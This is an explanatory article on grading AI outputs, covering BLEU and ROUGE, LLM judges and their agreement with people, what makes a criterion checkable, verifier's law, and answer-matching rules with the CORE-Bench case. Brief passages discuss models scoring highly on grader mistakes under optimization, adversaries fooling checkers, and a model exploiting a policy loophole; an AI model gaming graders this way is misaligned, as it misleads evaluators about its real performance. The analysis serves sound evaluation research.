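# Choosing a grader for AI outputs: deterministic checks, live runs and language-model judges

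## What a grader does, and how language models became graders

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system a task and scores its output. The *grader* is whatever does the scoring. It can be a few lines of code, a person filling out a form, or a large language model (LLM) prompted with what to look for. Pass rates on public leaderboards and in companies' internal pre-release tests are tallies of grader verdicts, so grading mistakes lead to mistaken conclusions about the system.

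More and more often, the grader is itself a language model, called an LLM judge, LLM-as-a-judge or autograder. The best-practice guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items", and notes that an LLM often does the scoring. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

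### The vocabulary, on one example

An airline's support agent might be a language model that can look up bookings, change them and issue refunds. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and conditions for success, such as "a frustrated customer wants a refund for a cancelled flight, and company policy caps such refunds at $100". One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Evaluators usually run several trials because a model's behavior varies between runs.

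A *criterion* is one requirement on the output, such as "the refund is at most $100" or "the tone is polite". Most tasks have several criteria, and an evaluator can use different graders for different ones. A short program can read the refund amount and compare it with 100. It can't assess tone well, so the evaluator might use an LLM judge or ask a colleague for that.

*Ground truth* is whether an output actually meets a criterion, regardless of the grader's verdict. If the agent paid out $120, the output breaks the cap even if every grader passes it. It is much less clear what determines ground truth for politeness. Presumably it is the judgment of some group of people, who may disagree.

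A *reference answer* is a stored answer that the evaluator accepts as correct and compares outputs with. For the question "What is the largest refund on this ticket?" the reference answer would be "$100". A reference answer can differ from the ground truth, because the person who entered it may have typed "$1,000" by mistake.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with weights, that a person or an LLM judge applies one by one. For example, a rubric might give 1 point for apologizing for a cancellation and 2 points for explaining when the money will arrive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word a little more narrowly, for a framework of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit conditions that domain experts helped write.

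Grading agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, also requires distinguishing the *transcript* from the *outcome*. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the complete record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results, and the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by telling the user the flight is booked. That message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

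A grader that reads only the closing message will pass this agent whether or not the reservation exists. If it doesn't exist, the result is a *false pass*, meaning that the grader accepted an output that does not meet the criterion. The opposite error is a *false fail*, as when a program that checks for "$100" rejects the answer "one hundred dollars". The two errors have different consequences, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each occurs. If 90 of 100 outputs are good, a grader that passes everything is 90% accurate but accepts all 10 bad outputs.

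It can be debatable whether a grader's verdict was an error. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, though by Anthropic's account it had found the customer a better solution. The verdict was a false fail if the criterion was "help the customer as far as the policy allows", but correct if the criterion was "do what the task's author had in mind", which would be a poor criterion. So a grader can apply its criterion faithfully and still produce a score that isn't useful.

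### Counting shared words

For about two decades before LLM judges, the standard way to grade free text automatically was word overlap, which counts how many words and phrases the machine's text shares with a reference answer written by a person.

The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n*, BLEU computes a precision $P_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then combines the precisions:

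$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\right)$$

The weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal, $N$ is usually 4, and $b$ is a penalty on outputs that are too short. With equal weights that sum to one, the formula multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by the penalty.

Suppose the reference is "the flight leaves at nine in the morning" and the output is "the flight leaves at nine in the evening". The reference contains seven of the output's eight words, six of its seven word pairs, five of its six three-word sequences and four of its five four-word sequences. The product of those fractions is one half, and its fourth root is 0.84. The output therefore scores 0.84 out of 1, even though a traveler who relied on it would miss the plane. The correct output "departure: 9 a.m." would score 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

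For summaries, Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar measures, which count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. The measures emphasize recall, meaning how much of the human summary appears in the machine's.

Both scores rely on good outputs resembling the reference word for word. This is tolerable in translation, because the source sentence determines most of what a good output has to contain. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, accepts BLEU as a good metric for translation but reports that it does not correlate well with human judgment on image captions or dialogue.

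An example from dialogue in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows why. One speaker suggests going to see a movie. The stored reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0.

They then compared the scores with human ratings of responses, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score, a version of BLEU that matches only single words and word pairs, reached 0.36. ROUGE reached 0.12, which was not distinguishable from chance. On technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric's correlation was distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the human raters does not explain these results, because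 when the researchers split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

Results for summarization were only somewhat better. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), five people rated each summary of a set of news articles, and ROUGE correlated only weakly with their ratings, although earlier studies on older data had been more favorable. A program that counts words is fast and always gives the same text the same score, but that consistency is of little use when the score is only weakly related to quality.

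### The proposal of 2023

By early 2023, chatbots built on LLMs wrote long, varied answers, but benchmarks mostly asked questions with short answers that a program could check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argued that such benchmarks missed what users cared about. In the paper's data, LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A version of the smaller Vicuna-7B, which its developers had tuned on about 3,000 conversations, scored 37.3. But when GPT-4 graded the two models' open-ended answers on a ten-point scale, Vicuna scored higher, with 5.95 to LLaMA's 2.61.

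They proposed letting a strong language model do the grading. Others were trying the same thing at the time, and the study's contribution was to test the idea systematically against human judgments. The researchers described three forms of judge. In *pairwise comparison*, the model sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it scores one answer. In *reference-guided grading*, its prompt also contains a reference solution.

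For the test, the researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered them. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in opposite order, and the researchers counted a reversed verdict as a tie. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

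GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures did much to establish LLMs as judges, but they exclude all ties, which here include cases where GPT-4 reversed itself. That leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons, on which random guessing would score 50%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time, while random guessing would score 33%. On the other turn of the conversations, the figures with ties included were 66% and 67%.

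The mix of models also affected the agreement rate. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, and the models tested, which ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, formed many lopsided pairs. A developer who compares this month's version of a model with last month's is judging a closely matched pair, where agreement is lower.

A further limit lies in what the study measured, which was agreement with preferences. Nothing in the 85% shows that the preferred answer was true. The human votes were not very firm either: when GPT-4's verdict differed from a person's and the researchers showed that person GPT-4's reasoning, people called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. *JudgeBench* (2024) later tested judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. A judge built on GPT-4o,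 a later OpenAI model, picked the correct one about 57% of the time, not far above a coin flip. Both results are now history as far as the models go, and current models are far stronger. The difference between matching people's taste and recognizing a correct answer has not gone away. (Zheng and colleagues also documented biases toward an answer's position and length, which matter enough to need separate treatment.)

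The study's other half was Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. LMSYS ran the site, and its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) ranked models on three scores that measure different things: a rating computed from 42,000 user votes, the MT-Bench score that GPT-4 assigned, and the MMLU score, which is based on an answer key.

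LLM judges spread quickly in research on text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers in the field from four major language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. The survey used language models to read the papers, and in a sample of 110 they matched human annotators about 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge. The survey deliberately excludes tasks whose outputs a program can verify by execution or exact match, so the 46% applies to open-ended text and not to AI evaluation in general.

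Of the machine-translation papers, 81.5% still reported BLEU, one of the older scores. More worryingly, only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against human evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for this check, on a representative sample, wherever scoring is automatic. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise treats LLM judges as a core part of evaluation practice whose reliability cannot be assumed.

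### Code, model, human

With a third kind of grader in common use, it is natural to sort graders by who or what does the grading, as Anthropic does in its guide. There, code-based graders are described as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free-form output, but they vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human graders are slow and expensive, but Anthropic treats them as the gold standard. It recommends using deterministic graders where possible, LLM graders where necessary, and human graders sparingly, for validation.

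This classification works well as a guide to budgets and engineering, but it is too coarse for deciding whether to believe a verdict, because it doesn't specify where the standard of correctness comes from. The code-based family contains string matching, software tests and checks on the final state of a database, which go wrong for unrelated reasons. A string match depends on the quality of the stored answer, a test suite on how well it covers what the software should do, and a database check on whether somebody chose the right record to look at.

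The model-based family is just as mixed. It includes judges that compare an output with a reference answer and judges that score empathy from a rubric. A judge that uses a reference answer has more in common with the string match than with an empathy judge, which has no answer key. A wrong entry in the key will cause grading errors for both the string match and the reference-based judge, as it would for a human grader who trusted the key.

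These cases differ in whether the standard lies in an answer key, in a specification that a computer can execute, in what happens in an environment, or in human judgment. If a program replaces the clerk who checks refunds against the $100 cap, the standard is still the airline's policy. A program that scored politeness by counting apologies would be just as fast and reproducible, but its scores would be a substitute for what people think of the message, and the only way to find out whether they are a good substitute is to ask people.

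## What makes an output checkable

An output usually has to meet several criteria at once, and some are much easier to check than others. In the airline's refund conversation, a program can check the $100 cap but not the tone. Criteria are also mixed within fields that people often call checkable, such as mathematics and programming, or uncheckable, such as writing. A program can count the fourteen lines of a sonnet, but no program can decide whether working code will be pleasant to maintain.

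So it makes more sense to treat checkability as a property of a criterion. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), a language model tags each criterion in a rubric separately, choosing from a fixed list one to three skills that a grader needs to apply it.

A criterion is checkable to the extent that a fixed procedure can settle whether an output meets it, using the information the evaluator has. That depends on four questions:

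1. Agreement: is there a fact about whether the output meets the criterion, on which competent people would agree if they knew everything relevant?
2. Access: does the evaluator have the information that settles it at the time of grading?
3. Comparison: can a program get from that information and the output to a verdict?
4. Cost: is the check cheap and fast enough for the number of outputs that need a grade?

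Agreement depends mostly on the criterion's wording. Access and cost depend on the evaluator's situation, so the same criterion can be checkable for one evaluator but not another.

Competition mathematics shows that people can agree on whether an answer is correct even when an evaluator lacks access to the information needed to check it. A final answer's correctness depends only on the problem and the answer, and no mathematician would dispute it. But the evaluator may be unable to judge the answer without what the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls privileged information, such as an answer key. Without the key, checking the final number is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the number alone doesn't show how the solver got it.

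Sometimes an output contains the information needed to check it, but the grader's tools remove that information. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, includes criteria about how a spreadsheet is built, such as whether a table uses Excel's data-table function or an equivalent formula. Some graders first convert the file to text, which replaces each formula with its current value. A grader that reads only the text can't tell a formula from a typed-in number, however capable it is. The benchmark's own grader can tell them apart because it is an agent that opens the file and runs code on it.

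The choice between a program and a language model usually arises when the grader has to compare the output with the criterion. Take the criterion "the message states when the money will arrive". People would agree on the verdict, and the grader has the message. But the agent might write "within five business days" or "by next Friday", and no short program will recognize every variant. An LLM judge can, and it only has to read the message, because the criterion is about a plain fact of what the message says.

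RAND, the US research organization, names costly human grading and naive automatic metrics as frequent bottlenecks in evaluating open-ended tasks. To test its grader against people, *BankerToolBench* collected human verdicts on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, or about a hundred per task. A team can do that once, but most teams couldn't repeat it for every new version of a model.

### Verifier's law

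Some of the vocabulary in this area comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* appeared in July 2025. By "asymmetry of verification" Wei means that checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. (That depends on the criterion. A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.)

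Other tasks are nearly symmetric. In Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the sum often takes as much work as producing it. Some outputs are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

Wei also notes that evaluators can improve the asymmetry by doing work in advance. Once somebody has solved the competition problem and stored the answer, or written test cases for a programming exercise, every later check is quick. In the terms used here, they arrange access in advance. This preparation doesn't always cover every possible answer. For the task "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but a grader still has to look up anyone who isn't on it.

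The "law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei spells out "verifiable" as five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what good solutions are
- checking one solution takes a few seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
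- it is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem by how good they are

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model can learn more when scoring is fast and accurate. Wei's example is Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one.

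This is a claim about what AI can learn, whereas the four questions above concern what an evaluator can grade. The two overlap, since objective truth corresponds to agreement, and speed and scale are part of cost. But grading doesn't require Wei's fifth condition, because a pass/fail test can work well. It doesn't always require speed either. A check that takes two days is too slow for a training run with millions of attempts, but it may be fine for deciding whether to release a product.

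Easy grading doesn't guarantee easy learning either. A computer can check a proposed factorization almost instantly by multiplying the factors, but factoring large numbers stayed hard enough for decades that much of the world's encryption relied on that difficulty. Wei's law allows for such cases because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but that restriction also makes the law hard to refute. Conversely, language models learned to write fluent prose largely by predicting text, even though nobody had a verifier for good prose.

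Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if researchers seldom build benchmarks around criteria that are hard to check, there is little to compare the solved ones with. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate grading can push evaluators toward whatever machines can readily score, and so toward proxies for what they wanted to know. It recommends treating automation as an explicit design decision, which in practice means writing down the criteria before choosing the grader.

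### Is checking easier than doing?

Puzzles like sudoku are easier to check than to solve, but John Wentworth, who researches the theory of AI alignment, argues that this doesn't hold in general. He made the case well before Wei's essay, in a LessWrong forum post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth thinks the opposite intuition comes from a famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most experts believe that some of them are hard to solve. But anyone who takes examples from NP has already selected for easy verification, so those examples can't show that verification is easier than generation across all problems.

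Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops.

Several replies objected that this comparison is lopsided, because the person writing the program can pick an easy one while the checker has to handle any program. One commenter gave a cleaner example, semiprimes, which are products of two prime numbers. Producing one takes a single multiplication, but someone who sees only the product has to factor it to check it. If the producer also hands over the two primes, checking is easy. Another commenter said more generally that in complexity theory, verifying means checking a solution together with a proof of it. A programmer can attach a proof that the program halts, or write it without loops or recursion, and the checker can reject any program that does neither.

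The most developed reply used the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a more exact definition of "tall", but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the checker without looking borderline. Wentworth also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

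The reply's author also noted that finding a security hole may be hard, but confirming one is usually easy once somebody points it out. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on the same idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase, but they can judge much more easily whether a suspected bug is real if a second language model points to it. A LessWrong commenter objected that this can show that a particular bug exists but not that there are none, which is what the user wants to know.

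A grader can confirm the criterion "the report contains an error" by finding one error, but to confirm "the report contains no errors" it must check everything in the report. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls a related problem the completeness blind spot. Suppose the task is to find all solutions of $x^3 = x$ and the output is "0 and 1". A grader that substitutes each number into the equation will find that both work, but however carefully it does this, it won't notice that −1 is missing. It needs another method, such as factoring the equation into $x(x-1)(x+1) = 0$, which shows that there are exactly three solutions.

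Wentworth went further in June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which describes a disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over how easy verification generally is. In a reply under the post, Wentworth argued that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave four examples. They are good examples, but they fail for different reasons:

- Which refrigerator is best for a buyer, by the buyer's own long-term values? Wentworth could not write down a test for this even with a perfect simulation of the buyer, because people don't understand their own values well enough. This is a problem of agreement, since nobody has settled what "best" requires.
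- A product needs a hundred workers to do their parts correctly, and it fails at launch. Did the worker who built one connector do the job properly? There is a fact, but nobody has the information, even in hindsight.
- A biology paper reports that a certain protein plays a role in inflammation after skull surgery. Again there is a fact, but the paper alone does not contain enough to establish it.
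- A contractor delivers a large chunk of code. Formal verification tools could in principle prove that it does what the client wants, but stating what the client wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. Here the obstacles are comparison and cost.

The difficulty with the refrigerator question, as one reply pointed out, is that nobody has stated it as a computational problem, not that it would take too much computing power. Another reply noted that a purchase can improve the buyer's life without being the best one available. "Good enough for this kitchen" is also much easier to check than "best", which requires comparing the refrigerator with every other one.

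So neither general slogan helps much in choosing a grader. But evaluators have an advantage because they write the task. They can require a page number for each claim or a proof for each theorem, and reject outputs that come without one. One commenter noted that websites do something similar. It is hard to verify that HTML from a stranger is harmless, so many sites accept only a simpler format such as Markdown. On the other hand, Wentworth's adversary can appear without anyone intending harm. If developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, or generate a thousand outputs and keep the one with the highest score, they are searching for outputs that the grader scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake.

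### Five hard cases

Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry, because checking the sum takes about as long as computing it. The sum is still about as checkable as a criterion can be, since the correct answer is beyond dispute and anyone can compute it in well under a millisecond with a computer. Evaluators need checking to take little effort in absolute terms, and making it much easier than solving is only one way to achieve that.

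A person checking a sum by hand might use a shortcut such as casting out nines, which compares only the remainders on division by nine. This is much faster than a full check, but it passes a randomly wrong sum about one time in nine and always passes a sum with two digits swapped. So a quick check can follow a fixed procedure and give a definite answer, but still pass wrong outputs.

A program can check a filled-in sudoku by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed digits are unchanged. It doesn't need a stored solution, and comparing against one could reject a correct answer, because a badly made puzzle may have two valid solutions. Small changes to the criterion can make checking much harder. A filled-in grid isn't enough to show that the puzzle has only one solution, since the checker has to rule out all the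 others. If the criterion is that an explanation would help a beginner, someone has to test it on beginners or judge how they would respond.

A forecast that resolves in a year, such as "unemployment will be above 5% next December", can't be checked yet because no program, model or expert has access to the outcome. Everyone can agree now on which published figure will settle it, and a program will be able to read that figure when it comes out. An evaluator who can't wait can grade the reasoning behind the forecast, but that is a different criterion, and well-reasoned forecasts are often wrong.

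One outcome isn't enough to judge a forecast stated as a probability. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, but neither score shows whether 70% was a sensible estimate. The average over several hundred forecasts is much more informative, so an evaluator needs many questions, and time for them to resolve, to tell whether a system forecasts well.

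"The report is comprehensive" fails an earlier requirement, that people agree on whether an output meets the criterion. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that a market scan, a review before a company acquisition and a scientific report each call for a different standard. It suggests a coverage check as one remedy, where the evaluator lists key facts that a good answer must include. People can agree on a criterion like "mentions the pending lawsuit", and a language model can usually check it. But whoever writes the list then decides what comprehensive means, so a report gets no credit for an important finding that the list's writer didn't think of.

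"The joke is funny" looks like the least checkable of the five criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) provides some evidence about how far that is true. It draws on 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including humor. People had already made these judgments for their own reasons, for example by voting on jokes, accepting scientific papers or merging proposed code changes. The paper compares three ways of predicting them: programs alone, programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and a model trained directly on the texts and the human verdicts. The gap between the last two shows how much of the shared preference people can't put into words, or at least how much the search for criteria missed.

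In coding, math, journalism and law, programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of preference. In humor, fiction and peer review, they accounted for between 61% and 85%. In fields where written criteria captured less of the preference, programs also tended to capture less. Humor was an exception, since written criteria did well there and programs did comparatively poorly. Much of what makes a joke popular can therefore be written into a rubric, even though a program can't apply it.

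Math and coding were not fully checkable in this data either, with a gap of 8% to 26% across the math tasks and 8% to 28% across the software ones. This may seem odd for fields with proof checkers and test suites. The explanation is that the criterion was different: the researchers were predicting whether people would accept, reward or vote for the work, and maintainers can turn down code that runs correctly. (They are also careful about the cause of the gaps. They tested several competing explanations, but don't claim to have shown that what remains is tacit knowledge.)

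The humor data also shows how a question of taste can become a question of fact. Whether one joke got more votes than another can be looked up in a database. Votes have obvious weaknesses as a substitute for "funny", because they depend on who was reading and when the joke went up. But using them forces the evaluator to specify who has to find the joke funny, which the original criterion left open.

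### Missing facts, missing standards and the two-expert test

Two experts might disagree today about either the forecast or the comprehensive report, but for different reasons. The forecasters lack a fact, and their disagreement will end once the outcome is known. The report's reviewers could have every relevant document and still disagree, because they want different things from a report. When a fact is missing, evaluators can wait, pay for better information or use older questions whose answers are already known. More data won't supply a missing standard, so somebody has to rewrite the criterion or decide whose judgment counts. Cases where reasonable graders remain split also raise statistical problems.

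Anthropic's practical rule is that two experts in the field who grade an output separately should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. If the experts couldn't pass the task themselves, the task needs more work. The rule also applies to the criteria given to a model judge, since vague rubrics lead to inconsistent verdicts.

The rule that two experts should agree on the verdict works well for ordinary product criteria. Two experts would agree that $120 is over a $100 cap, but they would probably disagree about what counts as "comprehensive", which is a good reason to rewrite that criterion. The rule can also expose a mismatch between a task and its grader. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that when a task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, tests that expected a particular location could fail an agent that had saved it elsewhere. Two experts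 who saw only the task description would have accepted the script in any sensible place. The rule can catch this mismatch only if the experts haven't seen the tests first.

Requiring experts to agree on the answer would wrongly exclude a forecast of next year's unemployment, because two economists may well disagree today even though the criterion is sound. Requiring that experts could pass the task themselves would likewise exclude an unsolved mathematical problem, even if a proof checker could verify any proof that a model produced. Losing such tasks matters little to a company testing a support agent, but they include some of the most interesting ones for measuring what the strongest models can do.

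Agreement can also be misleading. If two graders each pass a random 90% of outputs without reading them, they will still agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Experts who read carefully can also miss the same error. Two lawyers may both approve a memo with an invented citation because neither looked it up, and two bankers who see only the flattened spreadsheet may both pass the table with the typed-in numbers. The choice of experts matters too. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured the choices of editors and juries best and community votes worst, and that the criteria tended to capture less as more people judged. Two magazine editors might agree on a story that most of its readers would judge differently.

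So the rule tests both whether experts agree and whether they have the information they need to judge, but it provides little evidence that their verdict is true. When two experts disagree, it helps to ask each what would change their mind. If both name the same missing document or future event, the criterion is sound but the evaluator lacks the information to apply it. If one wants more detail and the other wants a shorter report, the criterion needs rewriting.

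### Graders by source of standard

Given the four questions, it also helps to sort graders by where their standard of correctness comes from. The standard can be an answer key, which stores the right answer. It can be an executable specification, such as a test suite or the rules of sudoku, which states requirements that a computer can apply to new answers. It can also be events in an environment, which determine whether a reservation exists or a forecast came true. When the criterion is what people think of the output, the standard is human judgment.

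Yin proposes a similar sorting, arranged as a ladder. On the lowest rung, a language model checks its own work. The next rungs are rules taken from the text of the problem, then objective ground truth such as a known answer or the result of running code, and then formal systems that can prove that nothing is missing within a defined domain. The top rung, a proof of completeness for every possible property, is impossible. Improving a grader moves it up the ladder only if its source of truth changes. In one of Yin's case studies, a checker passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the language model whose work it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. Yin presents the case studies as exercises of the framework, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

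Yin also warns that an answer key from another language model is external to the system under test but not independent of it, since the two may make the same mistakes. The ladder fits reasoning and fact-checking better than it fits product quality. It has no rung for politeness or humor, where the standard is people's opinion. It also puts stored answers and the results of running code on the same rung, although they go wrong in different ways, so the table below separates them.

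| Where the standard lies | Example of a criterion | Checkability it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | "The answer gives $100 as the largest refund on this ticket" | Agreement on one answer or a few equivalent ones, and access to it before grading. A program can compare fixed formats; varied wording calls for a model or a person. | False fail of a correct answer in an unexpected form; errors in both directions if the key is wrong |
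| Executable specification | "The filled-in grid obeys the rules of sudoku" | Agreement on the requirements, and someone who can write all of them as code. No stored answer is necessary. | False pass of an output that breaks a requirement nobody wrote down; false fail when the code demands something the task never mentioned |
| Events in an environment | "The reservation exists in the database" | Access to the state that settles the matter, which may mean running the whole system or waiting. Comparison is often simple, but cost can be high. | False pass when the grader looks at the wrong record or misses a side effect; false fail when the environment itself breaks |
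| Human judgment | "The tone is polite" | Enough agreement within a chosen group of people, and access to a sample of their verdicts. No program can make the comparison reliably. | Verdicts that follow surface features such as length, or that change with the grader; where opinion is split, there may be no fact for the verdict to get wrong |

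## Comparing an output with a known answer, by rule or by model

When an evaluator has an answer key, grading means checking whether the output gives the same answer as the key. People can usually tell quickly. A program needs a rule for every way two equal answers can look different, and most of its errors come from missing rules.

Suppose the question is "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" and the answer key lists "1/2". Six models answer "1/2", "1/2." with a period, "Answer: 1/2", "0.5", "$2^{-1}$" and "one half". All six are right, so if the grader rejects any of them, that is a false fail.

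### Five rules, from strict to tolerant

Exact match passes an output only if it matches the key character for character. It accepts "1/2" and rejects the other five. This is fine when outputs must come from a short list, such as the labels "positive" and "negative".

A normalized match first removes differences that the evaluator has chosen to ignore, typically in capitalization, spaces at either end and closing punctuation, so "1/2." matches "1/2". Removing too much causes false passes. A script that deletes all punctuation turns "-2" into "2" and "1.5" into "15".

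A parser looks for the answer inside a longer output, for example in a named field or after the word "Answer", and compares only that part. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a study of when reasoning models arrive at their final answers, has models put each answer in a LaTeX box, and its grader treats an output with no extractable answer as a non-match. Failing a right answer for being outside the box is correct if another program has to read the box, but it is a false fail if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can do probability.

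A numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers and accepts the output if they are close enough, so "0.5" passes when the key is "1/2". Python's basic number conversion can't parse "1/2", so a grader that relies on it can reject an output identical to the key. The evaluator also has to choose a tolerance. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, divide the difference between the two numbers by their mean and require a result below 1%. Under that rule, "0.333" passes for one third, but "0.33" fails with an error of 1.005%. If the right answer is zero, every positive number has an error of 200%, however small it is.

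Symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to check whether two expressions are mathematically equal. It accepts "$2^{-1}$" as equal to $1/2$, and it can confirm that $(x+1)^2$ equals $x^2+2x+1$, which a comparison of single numbers can't do. Many projects use the open-source library Math-Verify for this. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, and that parsing the answer key can change the expression it contains.

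Each rule in the table includes the steps of the rules above it. If the parser finds no marker, it uses the whole output. The numerical rule can read simple fractions.

| Rule | 1/2 | 1/2. | Answer: 1/2 | 0.5 | $2^{-1}$ | one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Normalized match | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Parsed field | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
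| Numerical tolerance | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Symbolic equivalence | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

A programmer could add a list of number words to catch "one half", but then the next model will write "an even chance".

The order from strict to tolerant is also only approximate. A purely symbolic check rejects $1+3.14$ where the key has $1+\pi$, while a 1% numerical tolerance accepts it. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, use this pair to show that the right verdict can depend on the question. The rounded form is wrong in an exact computation but can be acceptable in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value of π. A check that compares only the two answers can't distinguish these cases.

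### The CORE-Bench case

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on this benchmark and later 95%. The initial score was low partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…".

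Most of the rise in the model's score came from a change of scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools, rather than from fixing the rounding problem. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who run the benchmark's leaderboard, published a breakdown in December 2025 under the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The score went from 42% to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced the leaderboard's standard scaffold with Anthropic's less constrained Claude Code. Corrections to the grading and the tasks raised it from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them all correct. The instructions for some of these tasks could validly be read in a way the grader didn't accept. The team also dropped a ninth task, whose dataset was no longer online.

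So the scaffold accounts for about 36 points and the corrections for about 17, of which rounding is some unknown part. (The scaffold's effect was also specific to the model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.)

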